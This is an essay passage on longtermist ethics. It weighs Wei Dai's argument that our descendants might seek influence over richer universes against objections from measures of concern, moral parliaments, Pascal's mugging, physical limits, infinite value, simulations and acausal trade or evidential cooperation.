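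Under such a measure, a universe's size may not matter. Suppose we give two universes equal concern and spread it evenly over each one's regions. If 1% of the regions in ours contain something valuable and all the regions in the other do, the other is worth 100 times as much, even if it is smaller. Making it a trillion times larger with the same share of valuable regions would add nothing. Dai therefore argued that a richer universe could be worth more because good things fill more of it. He thought that with only 10^120 operations available, more than 99% of our universe would have no value under many plausible ways of spreading concern over space and time.

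Christiano agreed, but pointed out that a measure need not refer to literal locations. If it attaches concern directly to minds, for example, empty space doesn't reduce a universe's weight, and a sparse universe can count as much as a dense one. In *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (2016), Brian Tomasik, who studies how to reduce suffering, discusses a measure that gives more weight to beings that can be found with a shorter description. In his example, we could pick out a biological human by order of birth on the planet that started a post-human civilisation. To find a simulated copy of that person, we would first have to specify the right planet, compartment and simulation.

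If each extra binary digit halves a being's weight, a copy whose description is 20 digits longer counts for about a millionth as much. Since 20 digits can distinguish about a million copies, together they would weigh roughly as much as one person with the shorter description. A vast universe could then contain an enormous number of people without being much more important than ours. Tomasik notes that the same rule would reduce the weight of many beings in our own far future, so it doesn't simply favour our universe over others.

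Christiano expected the ratio to shrink towards 1 as people considered a broader mixture of measures. Suppose half of our concern goes to places, which gives our universe a score of 0.01 and the richer one 1, and half goes directly to minds, which gives both 1. Our universe then averages 0.505 and the richer one 1, so the ratio falls from 100 to about 2. This average is better justified than the one that fixed the larger universe at 1 by assumption, because every caring measure distributes the same total.

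### One average or many delegates

Dai thought that each measure, or way of spreading concern, should have its own delegates in a moral parliament rather than be averaged with the others. Bostrom and Ord proposed the moral parliament as a model of how to act under moral uncertainty. Each ethical theory gets delegates in proportion to its plausibility, and the delegates bargain and vote on what to do.

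In the example, averaging makes the richer universe worth twice as much as ours. A parliament instead has two groups, one that values the richer universe 100 times as much as ours and one that values the two equally. Because the groups differ, they can make a deal in which the first group gets 1% of the galaxies to fund a search for influence over richer universes, and the second chooses what to do with the other 99%. The richer universe therefore gets some attention even though a majority might vote against giving it priority.

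Christiano accepted that some delegates would value other universes much more than ours, but said these delegates wouldn't dominate, because a significant group cares about our universe. When Dai asked what followed from that, Christiano answered that other worlds seem much harder to influence, except through trade, so these delegates shouldn't greatly affect what we do in this one. He had also argued that someone split evenly between a theory that gives overwhelming weight to infinite universes and one that gives weight to all universes should probably still begin by preventing astronomical waste here. The resources saved could later be used for trade or research. The groups may therefore agree about the first step, however much more they think larger universes should count.

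A parliament also prevents a theory from dominating the decision just because its stakes are enormous. One commenter imagined "exponential total utilitarianism", which multiplies total wellbeing by the exponential of the population. With a thousand people, the multiplier is about 10^434, so the theory would dominate a probability-weighted average even if its probability were one in 10^400. The commenter concluded that each theory needs its own scale, and Dai said he had assumed this too. Sandberg and Manheim make a similar point about infinite value. They cite Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt's bargaining-based version of the parliament, in which no theory can dominate in this way.

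But bargaining can also reduce concern for our own universe, as Dai (2014) observed in *Is the potential astronomical waste in our universe too small to care about?* Suppose delegates don't yet know whether they live in a small universe or a large one. Total utilitarians have half the votes in each case and value the large universe 100 times as much as the small one. Their rivals have the other half and value both equally. If the utilitarians give up all their votes in the small universe for an extra 20% of the votes in the large one, both groups gain. But if the universe turns out to be small, the utilitarians have no influence over it.

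Our universe is small compared with one that could support 10^(10^120) operations. A total utilitarian who feels bound by this hypothetical deal would therefore have less say over how to use our galaxies and would have received nothing in return here. Dai recognises that total utilitarians may reject this argument, and suggests that those who do might seek influence over larger universes.

### How far concern can grow

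Dai divided total utilitarianism into versions with an upper limit on value and versions without one. He admitted that it isn't clear how the unlimited version could work formally, but thought that if it can, it very likely favours trying to influence larger universes. On versions with a limit, he saw no reason why larger universes couldn't be worth at least several orders of magnitude more than ours, unless the limit is particularly low.

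One commenter thought this might still exaggerate how much people can care. Dai's essay mentions a universe that could support 3^^^3 human lives, a number equal to a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below. The commenter agreed that larger universes could be worth orders of magnitude more than ours but doubted that anybody's concern could grow much faster than exponentially. He also suspected that this view was "too convenient".

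He also suggested that our universe may already have a substantial share of the total weight of everything that exists, which could happen if universes with simple laws get more weight. If our share is 20%, everything else combined can be worth at most four times as much as our universe, so Dai's factor of 100 is impossible. That factor is possible only if our share is below about 1%. A limit on concern therefore weakens the case for larger universes by restricting what we could gain from influencing them.

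A milder restriction would be to ignore duplicates, since some people think that many copies of the same mind matter little more than one. The larger universe could still support vastly more different lives than ours before running out of new ones. If a human life contains just a thousand moments at which it could go in either of two directions, there are about 10^301 possible lives, and our universe could run only about 3 × 10^93. Tomasik also rejects the view that duplicates matter little, citing an argument of Bostrom's. In an infinite universe, every possible human brain state probably exists already, so if duplicates added nothing, no one could make the world better or worse by causing pleasure or pain.

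### Pascal's mugging

Someone might object that a small chance of influencing an enormous universe is a case of Pascal's mugging. In one version, a stranger claims to control our simulation and offers to save a googolplex of lives, or 10^(10^100), for five dollars. Even if you are almost certain that the stranger is lying, the expected number of lives saved is still large unless your credence in the claim is below roughly one in a googolplex. So if you maximize expected value, it seems you should pay.

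Dai thinks a solution to this puzzle might show that we shouldn't try to leave our simulation, but he doesn't consider that highly likely, because the two cases aren't very similar. He also points out that he wants people to reach a position where they can definitively work out the right thing to do, which isn't the equivalent of paying. This is a good answer for now, since better philosophy would be useful even if we decided to ignore other universes. But it leaves open what a wiser civilisation should do if it has learned everything it can and its chance of success is still tiny.

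Tomasik discusses an answer from the economist Robin Hanson. If a world is large enough for one person to decide the fate of *N* others, most of those who believe they have such power must be wrong, because they can't all control one another. The chance that any one of them is right should then fall in proportion to 1/*N*. Multiplying that chance by *N* gives the same expected number of lives however large *N* is, so a mugger gains nothing by naming a bigger number.

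If this applies to larger universes, it weakens Dai's argument. Imagine a universe 10^30 times as rich as ours in which 10^30 simulated civilisations all hope to influence what happens. On average, each could control only as much as a single universe like ours contains. The calculation changes if those civilisations reason alike and make the same decision, because together they might control the whole universe. Another objection, from Yudkowsky, is that such a penalty could force us to disbelieve in our influence whatever evidence we saw, even if a mugger opened a fiery portal in the sky.

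### The limits of physics

Sandberg and Manheim restrict their claim that value is finite to a single universe that obeys physics as we currently understand it. The region we can reach and the time available are both finite. The Bekenstein bound, which limits the information a region can hold based on its size and energy, gives the reachable universe at most about 8 × 10^121 bits. The region therefore has a finite number of distinguishable states, so the best is only finitely many steps better than the worst.

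They argue that this holds even for someone who thinks that any amount of one good is better than all the other goods combined. Suppose there are three goods and the universe can hold at most ten units of each. If we value the least important good at 1 point per unit, the next at 11 and the most important at 121, then one unit of the most important good beats ten units of each of the other two, which total only 120 points. Finite values can therefore represent this ranking, even though it seems to require infinite ones.

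Sandberg and Manheim also argue that you should ignore an event's probability when it is so small that no possible evidence could convince you the event had happened. They set the limit at one in about *e*^(10^123), the number of quantum states of the visible universe. This limit is too low to defeat Dai's argument. On a linear view, a chance of 10^120 in 10^(10^120) of controlling the larger universe in his thought experiment would be worth as much as the whole of ours, and that chance is far above the limit.

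Our universe being finite doesn't weaken the case for larger ones, and could even strengthen it. If our universe is finite and another is infinite, even the best use of our galaxies would achieve 0% of the total value. Sandberg and Manheim accept that infinite value could return if Tegmark is right that every mathematical structure exists and we adopt a decision theory on which our choices matter beyond what they ordinarily cause. They consider it "a bit perverse" to use such theories this way, since supporters usually defend these theories by appealing to good consequences. They also hold that anything our decisions can't affect is irrelevant to them, which counts against pursuing value in universes we can't influence.

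Their remarks on risk pose a stronger challenge to Dai. Someone choosing between a certain $100 and a 60% chance of $200 might sensibly take the $100. If they will face the same choice a thousand times, the risky option becomes more attractive, because their average winnings from it will probably be close to $120. But no one can repeat a bet on which physical laws hold. A planner who dislikes risk could therefore accept all of Dai's probabilities and still refuse to sacrifice many secure galaxies for a small chance of influencing a larger universe. This objection doesn't apply to a search that leaves nearly all the galaxies untouched.

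### Infinite value

Carlsmith thinks we can't ignore infinity. *On infinite ethics* argues that we may be able to influence infinitely many people or other bearers of value, with or without a causal connection to them. In his thesis, Carlsmith adds that this possibility draws attention away from finite effects, even astronomically large ones. Compared with an infinite universe, the one with 10^(10^120) operations is as negligible as ours.

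Infinity makes the case for larger universes harder to calculate, but it doesn't remove the reason to care about them. Suppose one plan has a 10% chance of producing infinite value and another has a 0.001% chance. Both have infinite expected value, so we can't use ordinary expected value to show that the first is better. Ignoring other universes would be equally good by this measure if it had even a one-in-a-billion chance of producing infinite value. Carlsmith says that our theories start to break down here, rather than just giving counterintuitive answers. He thinks the problem defeats the hope of a simple utilitarianism whose supporters just accept its strange conclusions. A total utilitarian who took an infinite multiplier as proof of Dai's argument would therefore lose their way of comparing plans.

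In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) proposes restoring some of these comparisons by using the hyperreal numbers, which include infinite numbers of different sizes. Doubling an infinite hyperreal makes it larger, and dividing it by ten makes it smaller. If the prize in the example has an infinite hyperreal value *H*, the two plans are worth 0.1*H* and 0.00001*H*, so the first is 10,000 times as good.

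Ord observes that problems with infinities have led theorists to change their theories of finite cases, for instance by putting a limit on value or discounting the future. If his method works, avoiding infinities is no longer a good reason for such a limit, so one of the restrictions on the multiplier loses some of its support. But there is no natural order in which to add up the wellbeing of people scattered across many universes, so a planner would presumably still need to choose one.

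### Short-lived simulations

Dai's ratio also depends on how much our own galaxies are worth, which Tomasik argues people often overestimate. If advanced civilisations run many short simulations of planets like ours, most copies of us may live in simulations that end before anyone settles space. Those copies' efforts to improve the far future would achieve nothing, while anything we do to help others now would be repeated by every copy. This counts against the view of many longtermists that our effects on the far future matter enormously more than helping people and animals alive today.

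He estimates how much more valuable it is to aim at the far future than at the near term with the ratio

*T* × *D* / (*E*/*N* + *F*).

*E* is the amount of conscious experience on Earth in the next century or two, and *N* is the amount that an average civilisation will create later. *F* is the fraction of experience in advanced civilisations that occurs in simulations of planets whose inhabitants are about to settle space. *T* measures how much more intense and controllable future experiences will be, and *D* adjusts for how hard they are to influence from here.

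Tomasik's rough figures are 10^4 for *T*, 10^−3 for *D* and 10^−6 for *F*, and he suggests that *E*/*N* may be below 10^−30. If there were no simulations, *F* would be 0 and aiming at the far future would be at least 10^31 times as valuable as helping in the near term. With simulations included, that multiple falls to about 10^7. It depends heavily on *F*, which he says could be anything from nearly 1 to less than 10^−15. The multiple would be about 10 if *F* were nearly 1, and more than 10^16 if *F* were below 10^−15.

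If he is right, our galaxies are worth less in expectation than they appear, because most copies of us will never reach them. Larger universes then look better in Dai's comparison. But this helps Dai's argument only if people in a short simulation can affect the world outside, and Tomasik doubts that they can do so usefully. Simulators who want to understand their universe would learn more from advanced AI than from a world of primates. Our simulation might be one of a great many, in which case its results would matter about as much as one answer in a survey of 5,000 people. The simulators might also have values that we would hate to promote. These doubts directly weaken the case for larger universes, because they reduce the chance that we could do any good there.

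Unlimited computing power in the outer universe wouldn't necessarily give us a long future either. Tomasik thinks there might be millions of short simulations for every long one, and a long one would probably contain civilisations that run short simulations of their own. A commenter on Dai's essay argued that if Bostrom's argument shows that we are probably in a simulation, we might have to get through several levels of worlds like ours before reaching a much richer one.

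Dai replied that some richer universes would also simulate us directly, and that extra copies of us in worlds like ours wouldn't reduce what we could gain through the direct simulations. On reflection, he conceded that the extra copies would use more resources in total, because every copy would make the attempt, including those with no direct connection to a richer universe. He suggested that a future superintelligence could avoid much of this extra resource use by waiting, since worlds like ours would presumably simulate mainly the interesting periods of our history.

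## Whether trade between universes removes the need

Christiano said that other universes would be hard to influence, but he made an exception for trade. Civilisations in separate universes can't exchange goods or messages, but they might engage in acausal trade, where each does something the other wants because it expects the other to do likewise. If this works, our descendants could gain something from richer universes without escaping from a simulation, by using their own galaxies in ways that distant partners would welcome.

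### Two universes that never meet

Two hypothetical universes each have 100 galaxies and one civilisation. The first civilisation values joy and the second values beauty, wherever they exist. Because the physical laws differ, a galaxy in the first universe can produce 10 units of joy or 30 of beauty, while a galaxy in the second can produce 30 of joy or 10 of beauty. There will be 1,000 units of each good if each civilisation produces the good it values, but 3,000 of each if it produces the good its galaxies can produce more of.

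But the two civilisations face a prisoner's dilemma. Each would do better still by keeping its galaxies for its own purposes while the other switched. If the joy lovers kept theirs and the beauty lovers switched, the joy lovers would have 4,000 units and the beauty lovers none. Keeping gains a civilisation 1,000 units whatever the other does, so causal decision theory recommends it. If both keep, each ends up with a third of what it would have had if both had switched.

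Switching can be the better choice under evidential decision theory, because a civilisation's choice is evidence about what similar reasoners choose. Let *p* be the chance that the beauty lovers switch if the joy lovers do, and *q* the chance that they switch if the joy lovers don't. Switching is worth 3,000*p* units of joy and not switching is worth 1,000 + 3,000*q*, so switching is better if *p* − *q* is more than one third. This difference is 1 for civilisations that reason identically and 0 for unrelated ones.

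*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) developed this idea from a game by Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who think alike about odd problems each receive a letter. They can reply with C, which gives each of the others $2, or D, which gives themselves $5. Each person gets $5 if everyone sends D and $38 if everyone sends C. Hofstadter thought that people who think alike should send C, and called this reasoning superrationality. Oesterheld argues that a large enough universe contains many agents who think about these problems as we do but want different things, so we are already in a game of this kind.

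Later writers call this evidential cooperation in large worlds. Some reserve "acausal trade" for cases where each side models the other and helps only if the other would help in return. Evidential cooperation doesn't need a partner who can repay us. In Oesterheld's simplest model, *n* civilisations choose between a benefit for themselves and a benefit *b* for each of *k* others picked at random. If we choose to help others and every civilisation chooses as we do, each has a *k*/*n* chance of helping us, so we can expect *n* × (*k*/*n*) × *b* = *kb*. Even with *k* = 1, helping is worthwhile whenever it does more for the recipient than we could do for ourselves. The model assumes that the civilisations' choices are perfectly correlated and their situations identical, which he admits is unrealistic.

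### What our galaxies would be for

*Universes can specialize*, a forum post from April 2026, applies this to our whole universe. It argues that if people mostly get acausal trade right, they will fill our galaxies with whatever our universe is comparatively good at producing, given what cooperators everywhere want. Anthony DiGiovanni, one of the experts who commented, thought people who work on acausal trade already accepted this, at least as a starting point.

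The plans for a Fun Theory universe and for Pearce's gradients of bliss both assume that the best use of our galaxies is to produce what we value there. In the two-universe example, joy lovers who designed a perfect universe of joy would get 1,000 units, while cooperation would have brought them 3,000. A better understanding of ethics would reveal no flaw in their design, but they would still miss two thirds of the value they could have gained by cooperating.

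A pluralistic plan might do better. Emery Cooper, another expert quoted in the post, expects compromise goods to matter a great deal, because many value systems care about groups of complex minds and are partly compatible. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes evidential cooperation as a potentially strong way to fund goods that many value systems share. If a thousand civilisations each move one unit of resources from a private project to a shared good, the shared good receives a thousand units. This benefits even a civilisation that values the shared good only a hundredth as much as its private project. A free and happy society may be close to such a good. But *Universes can specialize* tentatively suggests that rigid goals, such as maximising happiness and maximising paperclips, leave little room for compromise.

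### Whether anyone is trading

A reader of that post objected that division of labour works only if people can move goods to where others want them. The author replied that the argument is for people who care about what exists in other universes. Total utilitarians do, because they value a happy life there as much as one here. But this restriction matters, since someone who wants to hear music gains nothing from an orchestra in another universe.

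Everyday comparisons can also make trade between universes look safer than it is. A commenter on *Who's afraid of acausal trades* discussed a story in which people leave an apple for someone who will later donate to charity if the apple is there. The donor eventually checks, so the apple helps cause the donation, but nobody ever checks between universes. Heinen (2022) goes further and argues that acausal trade is impossible whether the simulations it relies on are perfect or imperfect. This challenges trade through simulation, but evidential cooperation requires only that the parties reason similarly, so the case for it is separate.

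Even if the reasoning is sound, the gains may be small. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, points out that our choice is also evidence about civilisations that share our values, and if they switch too, they stop making what we want. Suppose the example has many universes of both kinds, and a fraction *q* of the civilisations are beauty lovers. If every civilisation switches, the joy lovers gain 3,000*q* units per civilisation and lose 1,000(1 − *q*), so they benefit only if *q* is above a quarter.

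When the gains from trade come from diminishing returns, they can shrink faster than the probability we assign to other kinds of civilisation. In one of Treutlein's models, value grows with the square root of resources, and two types of civilisation each spend some of their resources on the other's values. If each type thinks a random civilisation is equally likely to be of either type, each should spend half its resources on the other's values, and both gain 41%. If each gives the other type a probability of a quarter, each should spend only 10% this way, and the gain falls to about 5%. At a probability of a tenth, the gain is 0.6%. We should spend less on a rarer partner's values because it can do less for ours. With logarithmic returns, the gains shrink more slowly.

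Trade between universes is pointless if every civilisation ends up with the same values, since each would already be making what the others want. Oesterheld doubts that they will, because he thinks an agent's decision theory does little to restrict what it wants.

### A deal nobody actually made

Dai's 2014 argument about trading votes between small and large universes starts from a deal between two people. Tom is a total utilitarian, and Eve is an egoist who cares mostly about the near future. They think our universe is equally likely to support 10^120 operations or at least 3^^^3, the tower of threes mentioned earlier. They agree that Tom will give Eve everything he owns, $1 million, if the universe is the smaller one, and that Eve will give Tom $100,000 if it is the larger. Eve expects to gain $450,000. Tom expects to lose the same amount, but he is delighted because an extra dollar in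 the larger universe could help secure far more value.

We now seem to be in the smaller universe, so the parts of us that resemble Tom would have to act as if they had made the deal and stop asking for a say over our galaxies. This relies on updateless reasoning, which means following the policy that would have looked best before you learned where you were.

Oesterheld has an example that makes such reasoning more attractive. Two people will each get two buttons and may press only one of them. One button sends a portion of cake to the person pressing it, and the other sends 1.2 portions to the other person. The first person likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, the second likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry, and neither knows which flavour the cake will be. If the flavours are equally likely and both people act selfishly, each can expect 1.5 units of enjoyment. If they agree to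 send all the cake to whoever prefers the flavour, each can expect 2.2. They then learn that the cake is vanilla, so the strawberry lover will get nothing under the agreement. Oesterheld thinks the strawberry lover should keep to it anyway.

Dai was not convinced by his own argument. He noticed that he still cared about wasting our galaxies, even when he pretended to be certain that our universe was the smaller kind. He hesitated because the conclusion is counterintuitive, updateless decision theory may be wrong, and nobody knows what its mathematics implies for humans, or even what the complete mathematics is. The argument also made him more sceptical of the moral parliament. But he saw a drawback in forbidding the delegates to trade, because a person would then sometimes choose an option that is worse than another according to some of their moral theories and better according to none.

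One reader wanted the delegates to agree on a goal that responds to later discoveries, instead of handing over power. Another answered that both sides would want this deal anyway, since Eve's side always wants more influence soon and Tom's side wants it mainly if the future is vast. A third noted that a parliament deciding one step at a time will miss good trades across time, while one deciding everything at once has trouble when people change their minds about ethics.

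The most practical objection was that one party might be unable to keep the deal. If the universe had turned out to be enormous, the deal might have required sacrifices so large that they made a person less productive for years, and if one party can't keep a bargain, the other isn't bound by it. The same reader thought the deal was unnecessary, because a philanthropist who splits money between the near term and the distant future can give more to the distant future on learning that the universe is larger, and less on learning that it is smaller. That is good advice for someone with mixed aims, but the argument remains for a committed total utilitarian, who would not shift any money to the near term because 10^120 operations still dwarf anything happening today.

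Whether Tom's deal does any good by his own values depends on whether the larger universe exists or is merely possible. If only our universe exists, Tom gives up his fortune and nobody benefits in the way he hoped. If both kinds of universe exist and similar people live in them, Eve's counterparts in the larger universes may be paying Tom's counterparts. Tom would then gain overall, because he values wellbeing everywhere, and the deal would be an acausal trade rather than an imaginary one. He can't tell which kind of deal he has made without knowing whether the other universes exist.

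### The price of a galaxy

Christiano drew the more comfortable conclusion that, if trade between universes is possible, someone who cares only about richer universes still has a reason to want galaxies in this one, because they can exchange them for influence elsewhere. Similarly, a baker who dislikes bread still has a reason to bake it, because it sells. If the market works smoothly, how hard we should try to secure our galaxies depends on their price, not on how much we value what happens in them.

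Suppose a galaxy here can be traded for influence over a tenth of a galaxy in a richer universe. A person who values galaxies there 100 times as much as galaxies here can trade one of ours for something they value ten times as much. A person who values both equally will keep ours. Both people want the galaxy here, though they would use it differently. Christiano added that the exchange rate reflects the preferences of everyone who controls such resources, and that our own preferences are only evidence about theirs. He expected this wider range of preferences to weaken the case for neglecting small universes.

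High demand doesn't guarantee a high price. *Universes can specialize* gives the example of someone elsewhere who badly wants a particular QR code to exist in our universe. Anyone here could make one, so competition would drive the payment down to the cost of making it. We would earn more from our galaxies only by supplying something few others can.

Dai replied that Christiano was treating successful trade as the normal course of events, whereas he compared every proposal with simply creating worthwhile lives in this universe. He didn't think acausal trade was much more likely to work than the other routes on his list, such as persuading simulators to let us out. He was also writing for people who had thought hard about the far future but not about other universes, a group he believed included even MacAskill and Ord.

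Dai's reply undermines the claim that only the price matters. If trade has a 1% chance of working, someone who cares only about richer universes should value a galaxy here at about a hundredth of what it would fetch, and might do better by working on another route. But the advice to secure our universe first still holds, because people could live in the galaxies even if trade fails. Even people who care mainly about suffering could offer galaxies in exchange for preventing suffering elsewhere, although those who expect expansion itself to cause great suffering may not want to take the risk.

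A civilisation can secure galaxies before deciding what to put in them. If it permanently commits every galaxy to today's best design, it does so before learning the terms on which it could trade with other universes, and it can't adjust afterwards.

Trade between universes can weaken the connection between our universe's size and its importance. In a 2026 forum discussion of Bostrom's estimate that at least 10^58 human lives are at stake, participants contrasted his cautious figure of 10^85 operations with an upper limit of about 10^120. The person who had posted the estimate conceded that, because of acausal trade and evidential cooperation, how much we should care about the far future doesn't depend closely on the number. One participant would rather live in a much smaller universe if it were also much simpler. Under the weighting that Tegmark considers, a universe whose description is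 100 bits shorter can be 10^30 times smaller and count for about as much.

Dai said that when he reads bad news, he often thinks that at least we aren't in a much richer universe, and then wonders what the news implies about the people who live in one. If they reason as we do, our mistakes are evidence that they make mistakes too.

### What a trader has to know

Trade makes a planner's task easier in one respect, because a civilisation can supply what others value without settling whether they are right, just as a jeweller can supply diamonds without caring for them. A commenter on *acausal normalcy* concludes that our own values should guide our actions only slightly, since they are one sample from the many that exist across the universe. A planner would then ask less about what is good and more about what cooperators want, on which biology and the study of cultures offer some evidence.

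Oesterheld lists five conditions for a cooperator:

1. They care about the state of the world, not only about their own acts or experiences.
2. They care about parts of reality where other cooperators may live.
3. Others can work out what they value.
4. They have the power to help other value systems.
5. Everyone gains if all of them cooperate.

We can't trade with a species that cares only about its own members and whose bodies couldn't exist under our physics, because we can do nothing for it.

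The third condition looks hardest to meet, especially if value is as fragile as Yudkowsky believes. Oesterheld thinks it is less fragile, and he notes that we needn't satisfy any particular civilisation's values. If the values of evolved beings fill a fairly continuous region, a plan that misses one civilisation's values will probably suit another's. If they form small, isolated clusters, a plan that narrowly misses one cluster may suit no civilisation at all. We don't know which is true. It is also unclear whether to serve the values that distant beings hold now or those they would hold after careful reflection. Anyone who chooses the second has to say what careful reflection is, which is one of the problems that trade seemed to avoid.

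The cooperators also have to agree on a compromise without talking. Treutlein shows that they must all maximise the same weighted sum of their values to reach an outcome where none of them could gain without another losing. The obvious way to choose the weights is to score every value system from 0 (its worst outcome) to 1 (its best), but Oesterheld explains that this would give very little help to a civilisation whose one great desire is almost never achievable, so it might have no reason to join. Treutlein favours the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of everyone's gains over what they would have had without a deal, but nobody has settled what "without a deal" means when no negotiation takes place. Some groups may also do better by leaving the general compromise and cooperating among themselves.

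A trader can therefore be less sure about ethics but has to be surer about decision theory, the existence and values of distant beings, and the terms of a fair bargain. The people who take the idea most seriously don't treat it as a substitute for philosophy. Oesterheld recommends promoting moral reflection and, perhaps most importantly, making sure that future superintelligent AI systems reason correctly about decision theory. Finnveden's *Implications of ECL* concludes that longtermists who focus on creating good futures and those who focus on preventing terrible ones should care more about each other's values. Even a planner who is sure that preventing suffering matters most would then have to understand what the other group wants. Progress on these questions may be slow, because the Center on Long-Term Risk, where some of this research began, doesn't currently count it among its priorities,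 according to the center's *Overview* of the subject.

The order in which people learn things may also matter. The strawberry lover would have been better placed to make the agreement before finding out what the machine produced. Oesterheld infers that information could be harmful if it would greatly change how much weight people give to one another's values, and that cooperators should commit to updateless reasoning before they come across it. He doubts that we will learn such information soon, because it would take broad and reliable knowledge of the whole multiverse. But if he is right about the harm, a civilisation that explores the cosmos before it works out decision theory could lose bargains it would have been glad to make.
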